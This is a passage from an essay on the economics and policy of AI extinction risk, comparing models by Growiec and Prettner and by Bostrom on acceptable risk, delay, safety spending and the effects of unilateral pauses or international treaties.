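Their very low figures depend heavily on the level of consumption at which they assume living is no better than being dead. We infer from their results that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which puts the level at roughly a dollar a year. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's paper. The last column below shows the results with Jones's value of life in their model.

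| Coefficient | Largest acceptable risk in their paper | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

A planner who accepts a risk of at most 0.28% would reject AI on nearly all the estimates that worried experts give, but one who accepts up to 16% would proceed on Ord's estimate of 10%. So the paper strongly supports caution only if a year of life is worth far more than Jones assumes, or if the risk is higher than 16%.

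The discount rate also means that, with a coefficient of 1.5, the planner would refuse a 1% risk of immediate extinction but accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone 196 years later. Someone who thinks future generations matter as much as we do would reject such an AI.

Growiec and Prettner also find that society should be willing to give up a large part of its consumption to make AI safe. Even with a coefficient of 1, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but the 87.5% figure is for removing the risk completely, which nobody can do.

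### What people recommend

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that bans advanced AI with no end date. According to Bostrom, the ban would also cover research into better algorithms, as well as the computing infrastructure that supports advanced AI.

Their near-certainty of disaster and their pessimism about alignment research are enough to justify a long halt even if only living people count. In the version of Bostrom's model with a 3% discount rate, people should wait 93 years if the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, and should never launch if it never falls. So even if he and they agreed about whose lives matter, they could still recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how quickly researchers can make it safer.

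Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for a slower pace of AI development. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described humanity's passage to superhuman AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

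The case for a slowdown depends on how much safer AI becomes in the extra time. Growiec and Prettner report that Amodei and other industry leaders have put the risk at about 10–25%. If only living people count and AI would end nearly all deaths, a year's delay must remove about 7% of a 10% risk to be worthwhile, but only about 2% of a 25% risk. Someone with Amodei's estimates therefore doesn't need to expect much safety progress in a year to favour a short delay.

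People who argue for speed often start from a very low estimate of the risk. Marc Andreessen, who puts it at zero, wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. Even at LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, eliminating the risk would save 800,000 living people in expectation, far fewer than the 60 million who might die because of a year's delay. But counting 10¹⁶ future lives would reverse this result too, unless the delay exposed humanity to other dangers. Anyone arguing for speed therefore has to explain why future generations count for less, or why waiting would put them at risk.

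### If only one side stops

All these calculations assume humanity can choose the launch date. But a company or country that pauses may let a less careful rival take the lead.

Suppose the leading company's AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and its rival's has a 15% chance. Pausing for a year would cut the leader's risk to 9%, but the rival might launch first. If the chance of that is *q*, the overall risk is (9 + 6*q*)%, so the pause raises the overall risk if *q* is more than one in six.

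The objection fails if both companies' systems are equally dangerous, because the risk is then the same whoever launches first. Yudkowsky and Soares think anyone's superintelligence would be fatal, so they have no reason to want a careful company to launch first. But they still need other countries to stop, so they want a treaty.

Bostrom thinks the leading AI company could reasonably use up its lead by pausing to take extra precautions. Such a pause would end when a rival caught up, so it probably wouldn't become permanent. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so a pause would leave little time to make AI safer.

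A national ban could last longer, but he warns that it might exempt the military or drive the work abroad. Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, making AI advance more explosively once the pause ended. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

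According to a summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord is fairly hopeful that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He thinks that if progress is gradual, their leaders will see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. But he thinks that once AI starts to improve itself, a small lead could become a very large one, which would give each side a stronger reason to race.

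A treaty strict enough to stop everyone could also be hard to end. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban, or that enforcing it might require a totalitarian level of control. A permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe if humanity can't reach most of its potential without superintelligence. Suppose it can't, and that a treaty would remove a 10% risk of extinction. For someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, the treaty would be worth signing only if the chance of it becoming permanent were below 10%.
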